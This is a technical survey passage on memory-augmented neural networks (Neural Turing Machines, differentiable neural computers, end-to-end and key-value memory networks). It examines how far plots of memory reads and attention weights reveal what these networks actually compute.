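### Controllers with and without their own state

Graves and colleagues note that feedforward controllers often make the network's operation more transparent, because the pattern of reads and writes is usually easier to interpret than the internal state of a recurrent network. A feedforward controller computes each output from its current inputs alone, so anything it needs later has to be stored in the memory or the head positions, and a person can plot both. An LSTM controller can also keep information in its own state, so the plots may miss part of the computation, and in some cases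 the controller may bypass the memory.

This transparency limits what the network can do at each step. With one read head, a feedforward controller can transform only one stored vector at a time, so comparing two requires two heads. A recurrent controller can read one vector, hold it and compare it with the next.

Plots of where the heads read and write can also be more informative than the contents of the slots. Deleu and Dureau (2016), in *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, trained an NTM with a feedforward controller to recognize balanced brackets. The network wrote almost nothing to memory, so the stored vectors alone would have revealed very little about how it worked. Its read head moved one way for each opening bracket and the other way for each closing bracket, so the head's position recorded how many brackets were open. After training on strings of fewer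 than 12 characters, the network generalized perfectly to strings up to 20 times as long. Its accuracy declined slightly once strings were long enough for the head to run out of slots.

A plot also describes only the network it came from, and separate training runs of the same design can have different results. NTMs are hard to train, and Collier and Beel (2018) report in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* that several public versions failed during training. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) used a more stable version and trained ten networks for each of six tasks. At least one network per task solved all test inputs, which were up to three times as long as those in training, but only 35 percent of all the networks did so. The others learned less general solutions, so a procedure inferred from a successful network may not apply to them.

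### What the differentiable neural computer added

Two years later, DeepMind published the NTM's successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC). *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists three drawbacks of the NTM. Nothing prevents it from overwriting data it still needs. It can't mark slots as free, so it can't reuse them in an orderly way on long inputs. And it loses track of the order of its data when it jumps to a slot that isn't adjacent, because it keeps no record of where the sequence continues.

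The DNC keeps the content search and the erase-and-add write but drops the shifts. In their place, it has a record of which slots are in use and a record of the order in which it wrote to them. The usage of a slot is a number between zero and one. It rises with every write and can fall after a read:

usage_new = (usage + w − usage·w)·ψ

Here w is the latest write weight on the slot, and ψ, which the network computes from its latest reads, sets how much of the slot to retain. Suppose a slot has a usage of 0.5 and the network writes to it with weight 0.8. If the network retains the slot fully, its usage rises to 0.9. If a read head has also just read the slot with weight 0.9 and signals that the content is no longer needed, ψ is 0.1 and the usage falls to 0.09.

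To find room for new data, the DNC sorts the slots by usage. Each slot's allocation weight is one minus its own usage, multiplied by the usages of all less-used slots. For three slots with usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the allocation weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0. Almost all new data therefore goes to the emptiest slot, and none goes to the full one. The controller can write to this free space, update a slot it finds by content, or mix the two. Another gate lets it write nothing.

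The order of writes goes into a table of temporal links, L. The entry L(i, j) is close to one if the network wrote to slot i directly after slot j. At each write, the network updates it as follows:

L_new(i, j) = [1 − w(i) − w(j)]·L(i, j) + w(i)·p(j)

The value p(j) is the degree to which slot j was the last slot written before the current write. The term in square brackets removes old links to and from any slot that the network overwrites. If the network writes to slot 4 and then to slot 9, both with full weight, L(9, 4) becomes one. A read head that has just read slot 4 can then follow the link forwards to slot 9, wherever the two slots are in the table. The controller sets how much each read relies on following links forwards, following them backwards and searching by content.

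Two copying experiments show these mechanisms at work. In one, the DNC had to copy ten sequences with a total of 50 vectors using a memory of ten slots. The plots show it freeing each slot after reading it and then writing to it again. In the other, Graves and colleagues switched off the temporal links, and the network then had great difficulty learning to copy. This is stronger evidence than the plots because it shows the effect of removing part of the memory system. They used a feedforward controller for this experiment so that the network couldn't keep the sequence in the controller's state, but they used LSTM controllers in the experiments on stories, graphs and blocks.

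### Stories, graphs and the London Underground

In the Nature paper, a single DNC trained on all 20 bAbI tasks together, with 10,000 training questions per task and no labels for supporting facts. It read the stories word by word. Its average error was 3.8 percent, and it failed two tasks. The best earlier network trained on all tasks together had an average error of 7.5 percent and failed six.

The 3.8 percent error comes from the best of 20 training runs, chosen by its results on separate validation questions. A typical DNC was much less reliable. The average error over all runs was 16.7 percent, according to a table in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019). On questions that need two supporting facts, the average error was 39.2 percent.

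For the graph experiments, the network received a description of a graph as a list of triples, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line), in random order. Each name was represented by a three-digit number. Graves and colleagues trained the network only on randomly generated graphs, gradually making them harder, and then tested it without retraining on a map of the central London Underground and an invented family tree.

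| Task | What the network had to do | DNC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal, Underground | Name the stations reached by following seven given lines from a start station | 98.8% |
| Shortest path, Underground | Find a route of minimum length between stations four steps apart | 55.3% |
| Inference, family tree | Find a relative who is four steps away, such as a maternal great uncle | 81.8% |

On the random graphs, the best LSTM tested reached 37 percent accuracy on the easiest traversal problems after almost two million training examples, while the DNC reached 98.8 percent on the hardest ones after about one million.

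The family-tree task also shows how a network can divide its knowledge between memory slots and weights. The memory held 54 triples about parents, children and siblings. The questions used 400 labels such as "maternal great uncle", each standing for a fixed sequence of simpler relations. The network never received the definitions of these labels as input, so it had to learn them from the correct answers during training and store them in its weights. Someone who read all 54 triples would know how the family was related but not what definition the network had learned for "maternal great uncle", and changing the memory would not correct a wrong definition.

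### Following a route through the memory

The most detailed figure in the Nature paper shows the DNC traversing a map of seven Underground stations, described in 18 triples. The question gives Victoria as the starting station and the line to take at each of seven steps. The correct route passes through Green Park, Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Leicester Square, Piccadilly Circus and Oxford Circus again, and ends at Tottenham Court Road.

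The plots show that the network wrote each triple to a separate slot, then stored the instructions in the same way. While it answered, one read head followed the temporal links to retrieve the instructions in order, and the other searched by content for the next connection. In the last step, the second head's query corresponded to a triple with no destination, and the slot it found contained the full triple ending at Tottenham Court Road.

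Because the slots hold vectors, Graves and colleagues needed a decoder to read them. They collected 40,000 vectors that the network had written, along with the triples it was receiving as input at the time, and trained a simple logistic regression classifier to recover each digit of the triple from the vector. They then applied the classifier to the final query and the slot it found. The classifier works well enough to show that the slots contain the triples in an accessible form, but the published plot makes the contents look easier to read than they are. It omits names that didn't occur in the example, and its slot labels are the triples the network received when it wrote to each slot, according to the paper's Methods, rather than a decoder's output.

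A separate experiment also supports the idea that each slot held one triple. Graves and colleagues took a network trained with 256 slots and varied both the number of slots and the size of the graph. The number of slots the network needed rose in step with the number of triples. This also indicates that the answers depended on the memory, because a network that kept the graph in its LSTM controller wouldn't need one slot per triple.

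The most direct test of whether reads are faithful would be to replace the destination in one slot and see whether the route changes accordingly. The paper reports no such test. In *Differentiable neural computers*, a post for general readers, Wayne and Graves (2016) say that one can analyse how a DNC uses its memory by visualizing which slots the controller reads to produce which answers. Such plots make the reads traceable but don't show whether the reads are faithful.

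The evidence is weaker for the shortest-path task. A video of the read weights suggests that the network searched outward from the start and end stations until the two searches met. A correct search of this kind always finds a shortest path, but the DNC found one only 55.3 percent of the time on the Underground. The network may have carried out the search imperfectly, or the video may make a different process look like a search.

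Later work suggests that fixing the number of planning steps was part of the problem. Graves and colleagues gave the network ten steps between the question and its answer, whatever the size of the graph. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, compared this with a number of steps that grows with the graph. Networks trained with ten steps generalized poorly to larger graphs, and they worked only when they had between about five and fifteen steps at test time. Many of those trained with the growing number of steps reached an answer and then held it, however many further steps they had. The two kinds of network have the same design but had learned different algorithms, so a description of how "the DNC" finds a path can be true of only one of them.

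### A plan decoded from memory

In the last experiment, the DNC learned to rearrange up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board. Graves and colleagues call the game Mini-SHRDLU, after Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, an early program that moved blocks on instruction. Before each game, the network received up to ten goals, each labelled with a letter and consisting of up to six conditions, such as "block 6 below block 2". It then received one letter and had to achieve that goal. It learned by reinforcement, receiving rewards for the conditions it met but never seeing a correct sequence of moves. Graves and colleagues trained the DNC and the LSTM 20 times each, and only the DNC completed the whole series of increasingly hard lessons.

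Graves and colleagues tested when the network chose its moves. For 800 games, they identified the memory slots that the read heads used when the goal's letter appeared. They took each slot's contents at the time the network last wrote to it, which was up to about 60 steps before its first move. They averaged these contents into one vector and trained a logistic regression to predict the network's moves from it. The regression predicted the first move correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for predictions based only on how common each move was. They concluded that the network had made a plan and written it to memory before acting.

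The result shows that the stored vectors contained information about the first move long before the network made it. The claim that they contained a plan goes further. The network already had the board as input while it read the goals, so it may have stored the goals together with the positions of the blocks. A classifier might then work out a likely first move from this information, even if the network hadn't yet chosen one. The classifier was a logistic regression, which can't do much planning, and this supports the claim that the network had stored a plan. A stricter comparison would train the same classifier directly on the goal and the board.

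Decoding also can't show that the network used what the classifier found. One could test this by replacing the stored vector with one from another game with a different decoded first move and checking whether the network makes that move instead. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the first move depends on information elsewhere, such as in the controller's state.

Another plot used t-SNE to arrange the stored vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together. The vectors formed groups by goal letter. This confirms that the memory encodes the letter, but it is weak evidence of planning because the letter was part of the input at every relevant step.

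### Old data in freed slots

When a DNC frees a slot, it lowers the slot's usage value but leaves the content in place. Csordás and Schmidhuber found that content searches could therefore still return freed data. If the network gives the start of every sequence the same tag, a search for that tag can score an old start as highly as the current one. On a long version of the repeated copying task, the DNC produced blurred output and failed.

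They traced another fault to the temporal links, which become blurrier with each imprecise write. If two consecutive writes each have a weight of 0.8, the link between their slots is only 0.64. Following two such links leaves 41 percent of the original weight, and three leaves 26 percent. In the plots, the network hardly used its links and relied on content search, even though the links are meant for copying a sequence in order.

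The third fault was that the DNC's search compares the query with the whole slot, including the part it is trying to retrieve. If a slot contains a short tag and a long piece of data, the data largely determines the score, and the search returns a roughly even mixture of many slots. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask the parts of a slot that the search should ignore, which in effect separates keys from values.

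Csordás and Schmidhuber then changed the design to match each diagnosis. The DNC solved the long copying task perfectly once freeing a slot also erased its content and the network could sharpen its links, which it then began to use. Masking and proper erasure together reduced the average error on bAbI by 43 percent. These improvements are good evidence that the plots had identified real faults, because a wrong diagnosis would probably not have led to them. Yet the researchers could not fully verify their explanation of why the original DNC managed short copying tasks. They suspected that it learned a different tag for each repetition, but neither the written vectors nor the queries were "easily human-interpretable".

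### Small memories and known algorithms

The memories in these plots were small. An NTM's table had 2,560 numbers, and the DNC used at most 512 slots. One page can show every slot over the 30 or so steps of an Underground question. Graves and colleagues write that their "relatively small-scale synthetic tasks" were easy to generate and interpret, and that real-world data would require thousands or millions of slots.

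A larger memory gives a person more to inspect and also changes how the network behaves. In the traversal experiment, a DNC could use a bigger memory than it had in training. But when Shamshoum and colleagues took a network trained to find shortest paths and enlarged its memory from 200 slots to 1,000, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. They attribute the failure to the softmax, which spreads its weight over all slots. With β at 6, a slot that matches the query perfectly gets 67 percent of the weight among 200 slots but only 29 percent among 1,000, if the other slots have zero similarity to the query. Dividing β by 0.65 raises the 1,000-slot figure to 91 percent, and the same correction allowed the real network to handle much larger graphs. A spread-out read is also harder to trace, since no short list of slots accounts for most of what the network received.

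The tasks had known solutions too. Any programmer can write a procedure for copying, sorting or following a route, and a formula gives the best possible answer for predicting bits. Elizabeth Gibney pointed out in Scientific American's *Google's AI Reasons Its Way around the London Underground* that solving these problems would not be impressive for an algorithm programmed to do so. Because the researchers knew the solutions, they could recognize a loop or a tally in the plots. The network sometimes did something they hadn't expected, as with the item codes in associative recall and the sorting rule, but they could still work it out because they knew what every input meant and what the output should be. When a network answers open-ended questions, nobody has a list of candidate procedures to compare with its memory traces.

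These memories were also temporary. Graves and colleagues reset the NTM's memory before every new input sequence, so it held only what the network had written during the current one. Someone who read the whole memory could learn how the network was handling the current problem. The controller's weights held what the network had learned in training, including how to encode an item and where to write it.

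## End-to-end memory networks and soft attention (2015)

The end-to-end memory network keeps one slot per statement, like the original memory network, but it reads with soft attention and learns from questions and answers alone. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues introduced the design in *Weakly Supervised Memory Networks* (2015) and published a revised version later that year as *End-to-End Memory Networks*. "End-to-end" means the error in the final answer trains every part of the network, including the part that chooses what to read. They printed attention weights beside sample stories, so readers could see which sentences the network had weighted most.

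### From the question to the answer

The network turns each sentence into a key and a value by adding up word embeddings from two different tables, A and C:

m(i) = Σ_j A·x(i, j)

c(i) = Σ_j C·x(i, j)

Here x(i, j) is the j-th word of sentence i, m(i) is the key and c(i) is the value. A third table, B, turns the question into the query u in the same way. The network then makes a soft read:

p(i) = exp(u·m(i)) / Σ_j exp(u·m(j))

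o = Σ_i p(i)·c(i)

To combine several facts, it reads more than once, usually in three hops. After each hop it adds the result to the query and searches again:

u(k+1) = u(k) + o(k)

After the last hop, K, a table W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

answer = softmax( W·(o(K) + u(K)) )

Each hop can have its own A and C. The standard version reuses the values of one hop as the keys of the next, so it has fewer weights to learn.

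The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, yet it also teaches the network where to read. If s(i) is the score u·m(i) and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to o, the equations above imply

∂loss/∂s(i) = p(i) · g·(c(i) − o)

If moving the output towards a slot's value would make the right answer more probable, this number is negative and training raises the slot's score. A slot therefore gains weight by being useful for the answer, whether or not a person would regard its sentence as evidence.

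Because of the factor p(i), a slot with almost no weight also receives almost no correction, even if it holds the right fact. This may be why linear start helped. In this method, Sukhbaatar and colleagues began training without the softmaxes in the memory layers and put them back once the error on validation questions stopped falling. With 10,000 training questions per task, linear start cut the error on the bAbI induction task from 48.6 to 0.1 percent.

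### Word order and time

To preserve word order, the network multiplies each word's embedding, number by number, by a vector that depends on the word's position. For word j in a sentence of J words, the k-th of the d numbers in this vector is

l(k, j) = (1 − j/J) − (k/d)·(1 − 2j/J)

Position encoding weights the numbers in each word's embedding according to the word's place in the sentence, then sums the embeddings. In a three-word sentence with embeddings of 20 numbers, the first, second and third words have weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05 in the first number of the sum, and 0.33, 0.67 and 1 in the last. "John saw David" and "David saw John", the example that Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave their reviewers, therefore produce different vectors. On the task with questions such as "What is north of the kitchen?", position encoding reduced the error from 31.8 percent to zero with 10,000 training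 questions.

To mark the order of sentences, the network adds a learned vector T_A(i) to each key and another, T_C(i), to each value. The index i counts back from the question, so the latest sentence is always number 1. Deleting a sentence therefore changes the keys and values of every earlier sentence, because each moves one place closer to the question. An editor could avoid this by leaving an empty slot in place of the deleted sentence. The network may also tolerate small shifts, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues inserted empty slots at random during training (10 percent of the story's length) to make it less dependent on exact positions.

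### Reading the attention tables

The revised paper includes one sample story for each of the twenty bAbI tasks, and the following rows come from three of those stories. The labels, which the network never received, mark the supporting facts.

| Question | Stored sentence | Labelled | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is John? | John went to the bedroom | No | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
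| | John travelled to the bathroom | Yes | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Where is the milk? | John took the milk there | Yes | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | John moved to the hallway | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| What is Gertrude afraid of? | Gertrude is a cat | Yes | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Cats are afraid of wolves | Yes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| | Sheep are afraid of wolves | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

In the first story, the network initially divides its attention between two of John's moves, then focuses on the later one. In the second story, it reads the sentence about the milk twice. By the third hop, the query also includes what the network read about John, so it can match the sentence about him moving to the hallway, even though that sentence doesn't mention milk. The network answers all three questions correctly.

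The Gertrude story shows that a sentence can help the network answer without being relevant. At the third hop, the network gives 0.31 of its weight to the sentence about sheep and 0.07 to "Mice are afraid of wolves". Gertrude is a cat, so no person would cite either sentence. But both mention wolves, as the relevant sentence does, so the values of all three push the answer in the same direction, and shifting weight to the relevant one would reduce the training loss very little.

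The tables can also help locate errors. For a question about the way from the kitchen to the bedroom, the correct answer is south, then west. All three hops gave full weight to an irrelevant sentence, "The hallway is north of the kitchen", and the network answered north, north. In another story, which consisted of only the two supporting facts, the network read both but answered "no" instead of "yes". The error was therefore not in the choice of sentences, though with only those two available the network could hardly have chosen wrong ones.

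An attention weight does not say how much a sentence contributed to the answer. Because each hop simply adds to the query, the final score of a word w in the standard version is

score(w) = W(w)·u(1) + Σ_k Σ_i p_k(i)·[W(w)·c_k(i)]

where W(w) is the row of W for that word. Each slot contributes its attention weight multiplied by the match between its value and the word. To take invented numbers, a slot with a weight of 0.9 and a match of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while a slot with a weight of 0.1 and a match of 3 adds 0.3. The tables print only the weights. They also omit the first term, through which the question influences the answer without any memory read. A network that had learned to guess from the question alone could still produce a convincing attention table.

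Earlier hops also stay in the sum, so judging the network by its last read alone is risky. Liu and Perez (2016) reimplemented the design in *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* and gave an example in which the question was "Who gave the football?" and the supporting fact was "Fred passed the football to Mary". This sentence received weights of 0.10, 0.64 and 0.93 over three hops, but the network answered "Mary" instead of "Fred". Most of the weight in the first hop went to two other sentences, and Liu and Perez blame misleading information from the earlier hops for the error. They didn't test this by removing the first read. The supporting fact names both people, so the network may instead have read the right sentence and picked the wrong name.

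Their own version adds a learned gate T, a vector of numbers between zero and one that sets how much of each read enters the query:

u(k+1) = T(k)·o(k) + (1 − T(k))·u(k)

On the football story, the gates averaged 0.22, 0.23 and 0.45 over the three hops, and the network answered "Fred". Anyone inspecting this version needs the gates as well as the attention weights. A network trained on real restaurant conversations often used the memory in the first and third hops but largely ignored it in the second, though an attention table would still list a full set of weights for that hop.

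Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that the network learned to focus on the correct sentences in most tasks, but they don't report how often it did so over a whole test set. In the printed size-reasoning example, the first-hop weights add up to only 0.21, so the remaining weight must have been on sentences or empty slots that the table leaves out.

### Errors, hops and repeated runs

The table gives average error rates on the twenty bAbI tasks, in percent, by the number of training questions per task.

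| Model | Labelled facts | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original memory network, extended version | Yes | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| End-to-end memory network, best version | No | 12.4 | 4.2 |
| Original memory network with a word-matching rule | No | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| LSTM | No | 51.3 | 36.4 |

Soft reads therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the hard-read network lost when trained without labels, especially with more training data. Two figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table, but neither difference affects the comparison. The text has 12.6 percent instead of 12.4 for the smaller training set, and 53.6 percent instead of 52.1 for one result on the induction task.

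The 4.2 percent comes from a larger network with an extra nonlinear step after each hop. Its error on path finding was 2.3 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the best smaller network, whose average error was 6.6 percent. On induction, however, the larger network got 51.8 percent wrong, compared with 0.4 percent for the smaller one.

With 10,000 questions per task and one network for all tasks, the average error fell from 24.5 percent with one hop to 10.9 percent with two and 7.9 percent with three. Most of the benefit came from the second hop, even on questions that need three supporting facts, where the error fell from 80.0 percent to 15.8 and then 14.0 percent. The two-hop network may have answered these three-fact questions by gathering two facts in a single soft read or by finding a shortcut. Either way, the hops don't correspond one to one with steps in a person's reasoning.

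Results also varied widely between training runs, and on some tasks a run could fail badly. In the first version of the paper, Sukhbaatar and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten networks, which would give ten attention tables for every answer. In the revised version, they trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. They told reviewers that choosing the run with the best validation performance reliably gives good test results. Liu and Perez trained each network 100 times on the smaller dataset and chose the best by validation. Their 86.1 percent average accuracy matched the original result for the same configuration. The published error rates are therefore reproducible, but both they and the attention tables describe selected networks.

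### Predicting the next word

The same design can model ordinary text. Each slot then holds one earlier word, and the first query is a fixed vector because there is no question. The usual measure is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 111 means that the model's uncertainty about each word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 111 equally likely words.

On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the memory network reached a perplexity of 111, against 115 for an LSTM. On Text8, which contains 100 million characters from Wikipedia, it reached 147 against 154. The paper's text gives 115 as the Penn Treebank score for a plain recurrent network and a structurally constrained variant, but its table lists 129 for the plain network and 115 for both the variant and the LSTM. Reviewers considered the improvements small and asked for significance tests, and the Text8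 result comes from a single training run. The experiments show that the design works on real text, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than an LSTM.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also plotted how much weight each hop gave to each memory position, averaged over the test set. Some hops concentrated on the most recent words, others spread their attention over the whole memory, and the two types tended to alternate. The researchers compared this pattern to an older method that combines statistics on short word sequences with a cache of recently used words. The averages suggest that hops had different roles, but they can't show which earlier words influenced a particular prediction.

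### What to store in a slot

Each sentence in the bAbI stories states one simple fact, so it is a natural unit to store in a memory slot, but real prose has no such obvious unit. Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, compared several units on the Children's Book Test, a dataset they built from 108 freely available books. Each question consists of twenty consecutive sentences and a twenty-first with a word missing, and the model picks the word from ten candidates.

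The slots held single words, whole sentences, or five-word windows centred on each mention of a candidate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by type of missing word.

| Content of a slot | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 43.1 | 56.2 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Five-word window | 49.3 | 55.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Whole sentence | 31.8 | 30.5 | 50.2 | 32.6 |
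| Five-word window, trained towards one best window | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

Memory slots that held whole sentences were the easiest for a person to interpret, but they gave the worst results. The sentences in these books average more than 20 words, and one vector has to represent all the words in a sentence, so the few relevant ones probably get lost. Windows worked better for names, while single words worked better for verbs and prepositions, which depend mostly on nearby text. An LSTM that read the whole passage scored 41.8 percent on names, compared with 81.6 percent for people.

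The largest improvement on names came from changing how the network learned which window of text to read. The dataset has no labelled evidence, so Hill and colleagues inferred a target from the answer. If the missing word is "Baxter", the right window is presumably one centred on "Baxter". When there are several such windows, the procedure picks the one the network already scores highest and trains the network to score it above the windows of all other candidates. Picking one of the answer's windows at random did not work. Hill and colleagues think the method helped because learning where to read and how to use the result is hard to optimize at the same time, and a definite target separates the two.

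The model makes a hard choice only during training. At test time, it scores each candidate by summing the attention weights on all of that candidate's windows. On a separate set of questions about CNN news articles, the model answered 66.8 percent correctly with this soft sum, compared with 62.0 percent with a hard choice.

This method links the read to the answer more closely than the bAbI networks do. The answer is the candidate whose windows receive the most weight, and no later stage can change it. The reads are therefore faithful in a narrow sense, but a window can lead to the right answer without containing a reason for it. In one passage, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher that Mr. Cropper is set against female teachers. Cropper turns out to be polite, and the question is who "had exaggerated matters a little". A person would explain the answer by citing the warning and Cropper's manners.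 The only slot for "Baxter" comes from the sentence "Mr. Baxter privately had no hope that they would", and a five-word window around the name includes neither the warning nor Cropper's manners.

Knowledge in the weights also contributed to accuracy. When Hill and colleagues replaced the candidates with anonymous placeholders, accuracy fell from 66.6 to 58.1 percent on names and from 63.0 to 47.3 percent on common nouns. The network had evidently learned which words tend to fit which contexts, and clearing the slots would not remove that knowledge.

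### The price of dropping the labels

Once memory networks no longer needed labelled facts, researchers could train them on any collection of questions and answers, or on plain text. But without those labels, training no longer guarded against memory reads like the one about sheep in the Gertrude story.

An experiment in the first version of the paper suggests that the sentences people label as supporting facts can differ from those most useful for the network to read. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained one network with its attention fixed entirely on the labelled sentences and compared it with the ordinary network, using 1,000 training questions per task for both. Training with the labels cut the error on questions with three supporting facts from 57.7 to 14.7 percent. However, it raised the error on size reasoning from 10.3 to 38.0 percent and also worsened results on yes/no questions and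 lists. They conclude that the ordinary network had found a more efficient solution by spreading its attention over several sentences. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary network because its results are averages over ten trained copies, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap on size reasoning.

Labels can still serve as a check after training. On bAbI, one could count how often the network gives the most weight to a labelled sentence, and how often it answers correctly when it gives the most weight to an unlabelled one. Nobody had labelled the evidence in the children's books, so people would have had to do that before making the same comparison.

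## Key-value memory networks (2016 to 2017)

In the end-to-end memory network, a slot's key and value are two encodings of the same sentence. A key-value memory network lets designers put different content in the key and the value. Miller, Fisch and colleagues introduced the design at Facebook AI Research in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (2016), to answer questions about films from either a database or Wikipedia. They wanted keys that are easy to match to questions and values that are easy to match to answers. In *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), Gershman, Fiete and Irie compare the keys to a book's index, which helps readers find a subject but contains no information about it.

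### Hashing, addressing and reading

The network first uses key hashing to narrow a large memory down to a few candidate slots. It keeps only slots whose key shares at least one word with the question, ignoring words that occur 1,000 times or more, such as "the". This step is ordinary text search and involves no learning.

In the next step, key addressing, the network turns the question x into a query and gives each candidate slot an attention weight:

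q(1) = A·Φx(x)

p(i) = softmax( q(1)·A·Φk(k(i)) )

Here k(i) is the key of slot i, the softmax runs over the candidate slots, and A is a learned table of embeddings. Φx and Φk are feature maps, fixed rules that turn a text into a list of the words it contains. Value reading then averages the values, using a feature map Φv of their own:

o(1) = Σ_i p(i)·A·Φv(v(i))

Before the next hop, the network adds the result to the query and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix R, which differs from hop to hop:

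q(j+1) = R(j)·(q(j) + o(j))

The model repeats the addressing and reading steps with the new query. After the last hop, H, it returns the candidate answer y with the highest score q(H+1)·B·Φy(y), where B is another embedding table that can be the same as A. Training adjusts A, B and the R matrices using only questions and their answers.

The network hashes only once, so every hop is limited to slots that share an informative word with the question. In the story about Joe and the milk, hashing on "Where is the milk now?" would exclude the sentence about Joe going to the office.

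### *Blade Runner* as triples and as text

The database stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The subject and relation form the key, and the object is the value. Miller and colleagues also stored every triple in reverse, with a separate symbol for the reversed relation, so that the network could also find the subject when a question gave the object.

| Key | Value | Question it helps to answer |
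|---|---|---|
| Blade Runner, directed by | Ridley Scott | Who directed Blade Runner? |
| Ridley Scott, directed by (reversed) | Blade Runner | What did Ridley Scott direct? |
| Blade Runner, release year | 1982 | What year was Blade Runner released? |

For the first question, hashing finds the slots with "Blade Runner" in their keys. A well-trained network then gives most of the weight to the "directed by" key and reads out "Ridley Scott". A plain memory network has to store the whole triple in one slot, so the director's name affects the match even though the question doesn't contain it, and the returned vector includes the film and the relation as well as the answer.

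Text isn't already divided into subjects and objects, so Miller and colleagues cut each article into windows of seven words and kept those centred on an entity, such as a name or a film title. If each name counts as one word, the window around the director in the article on *Blade Runner* is "film directed by Ridley Scott and starring Harrison Ford". In one slot, the key is this window and the value is its centre word, "Ridley Scott". In another, the key is the same window plus the article's title, "Blade Runner", and the value is the title alone. The second slot helps answer the question "What did Ridley Scott direct?" Each key also includes a symbol that marks the type of slot.

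The article's opening sentence has eleven words between the title and the director's name, so the first slot doesn't mention the film. This may be one reason the network did worse at naming a film's director from the articles (79 percent correct) than at naming a director's film (91 percent).

### WikiMovies and WikiQA

To compare databases with text as sources of answers, Miller and colleagues built WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions of 13 types, by filling other names into question patterns from SimpleQuestions. The network could look for answers in a curated database of film facts, in the opening sections of about 17,000 Wikipedia articles, or in a second database that software had extracted from those articles. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept only facts whose entities also appear in the articles. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which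 the top answer was correct.

| Source of facts | Key-value memory network | Plain memory network | Embeddings only, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated database | 93.9 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
| Wikipedia articles | 76.2 | 69.9 | 54.4 |
| Extracted database | 68.3 | 63.4 | 54.4 |

Separating keys from values helped most with the curated database, where subject, relation and object were already separate. The extracted database gave the worst results because the extraction software made many mistakes. Only 56 percent of its subject-object pairs matched the curated database. One entry for *Blade Runner* reads "special police, Blade retired Blade Runner", a garbled version of a sentence about police hunting down artificial humans, so people can read the entry but can't learn anything true from it.

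The choice of keys and values made a large difference when the network read documents. These figures are for the key-value network on the development questions, which Miller and colleagues used to choose settings.

| What a slot contains | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| A sentence as both key and value | 52.4 |
| A window as key, its centre word as value | 66.8 |
| The same, plus slots with the page title as value | 74.1 |
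| The same, with separate embeddings for centre words | 76.9 |

With whole sentences in memory, the network did no better than the model without a memory. Page titles worked well as values partly because many of the questions ask for a film. Watanabe, Dhingra and Salakhutdinov (2017) point out in *Question Answering from Unstructured Text by Retrieval and Comprehension* that using titles this way builds prior knowledge about the dataset into the memory. Without that knowledge, they retrieved whole articles and read them with a recurrent network, which raised accuracy from 76.2 to 85.8 percent.

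Miller and colleagues also investigated why text was harder than the database. They used sentence templates to turn the database into artificial articles containing exactly the same facts. Accuracy fell from 93.9 percent with the database to 82.9 percent with articles that used a single template for each relation, and to 80.0 percent with varied templates. With single templates, replacing the film's name with "it" in many sentences lowered accuracy to 76.0 percent, and joining facts into longer sentences lowered accuracy to 74.0 percent. The largest loss therefore came from putting the facts into sentences.

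The WikiQA dataset asks a model to pick the sentence in a Wikipedia article that best answers a question. For this task, each key was a seven-word window and its value was the whole sentence around it. Models were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each question: 1 if the first correct sentence ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second. The key-value network scored 0.727, compared with 0.524 for a plain memory network and 0.723 for the best earlier system. The lead over the earlier system is too small to mean much, but the gap between the two memory networks is further evidence for separating keys from values.

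### Why people could read the slots

Training determines what a neural Turing machine writes into its slots, but people or their software fill the slots of a key-value memory network. The feature maps determine which words make up each key and value. Training changes only the embeddings and matrices that the network uses to match keys and read values, so the slot for the director of *Blade Runner* still contains the words "Ridley Scott" afterward. *An Efficient Memory-Augmented Transformer for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2022) describes a later use of this approach, with millions of slots that each have an encoded question as the key and the encoded answer as the value.

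Miller and colleagues published no attention weights, so we can infer that their slots are legible only from the design. Legibility also doesn't make editing simple. If someone replaces "Ridley Scott" in the first slot of the *Blade Runner* table with another name, the reversed slot still supports the old answer to "What did Ridley Scott direct?" If the memory stores document text instead, an editor would have to find every window that mentions the director.

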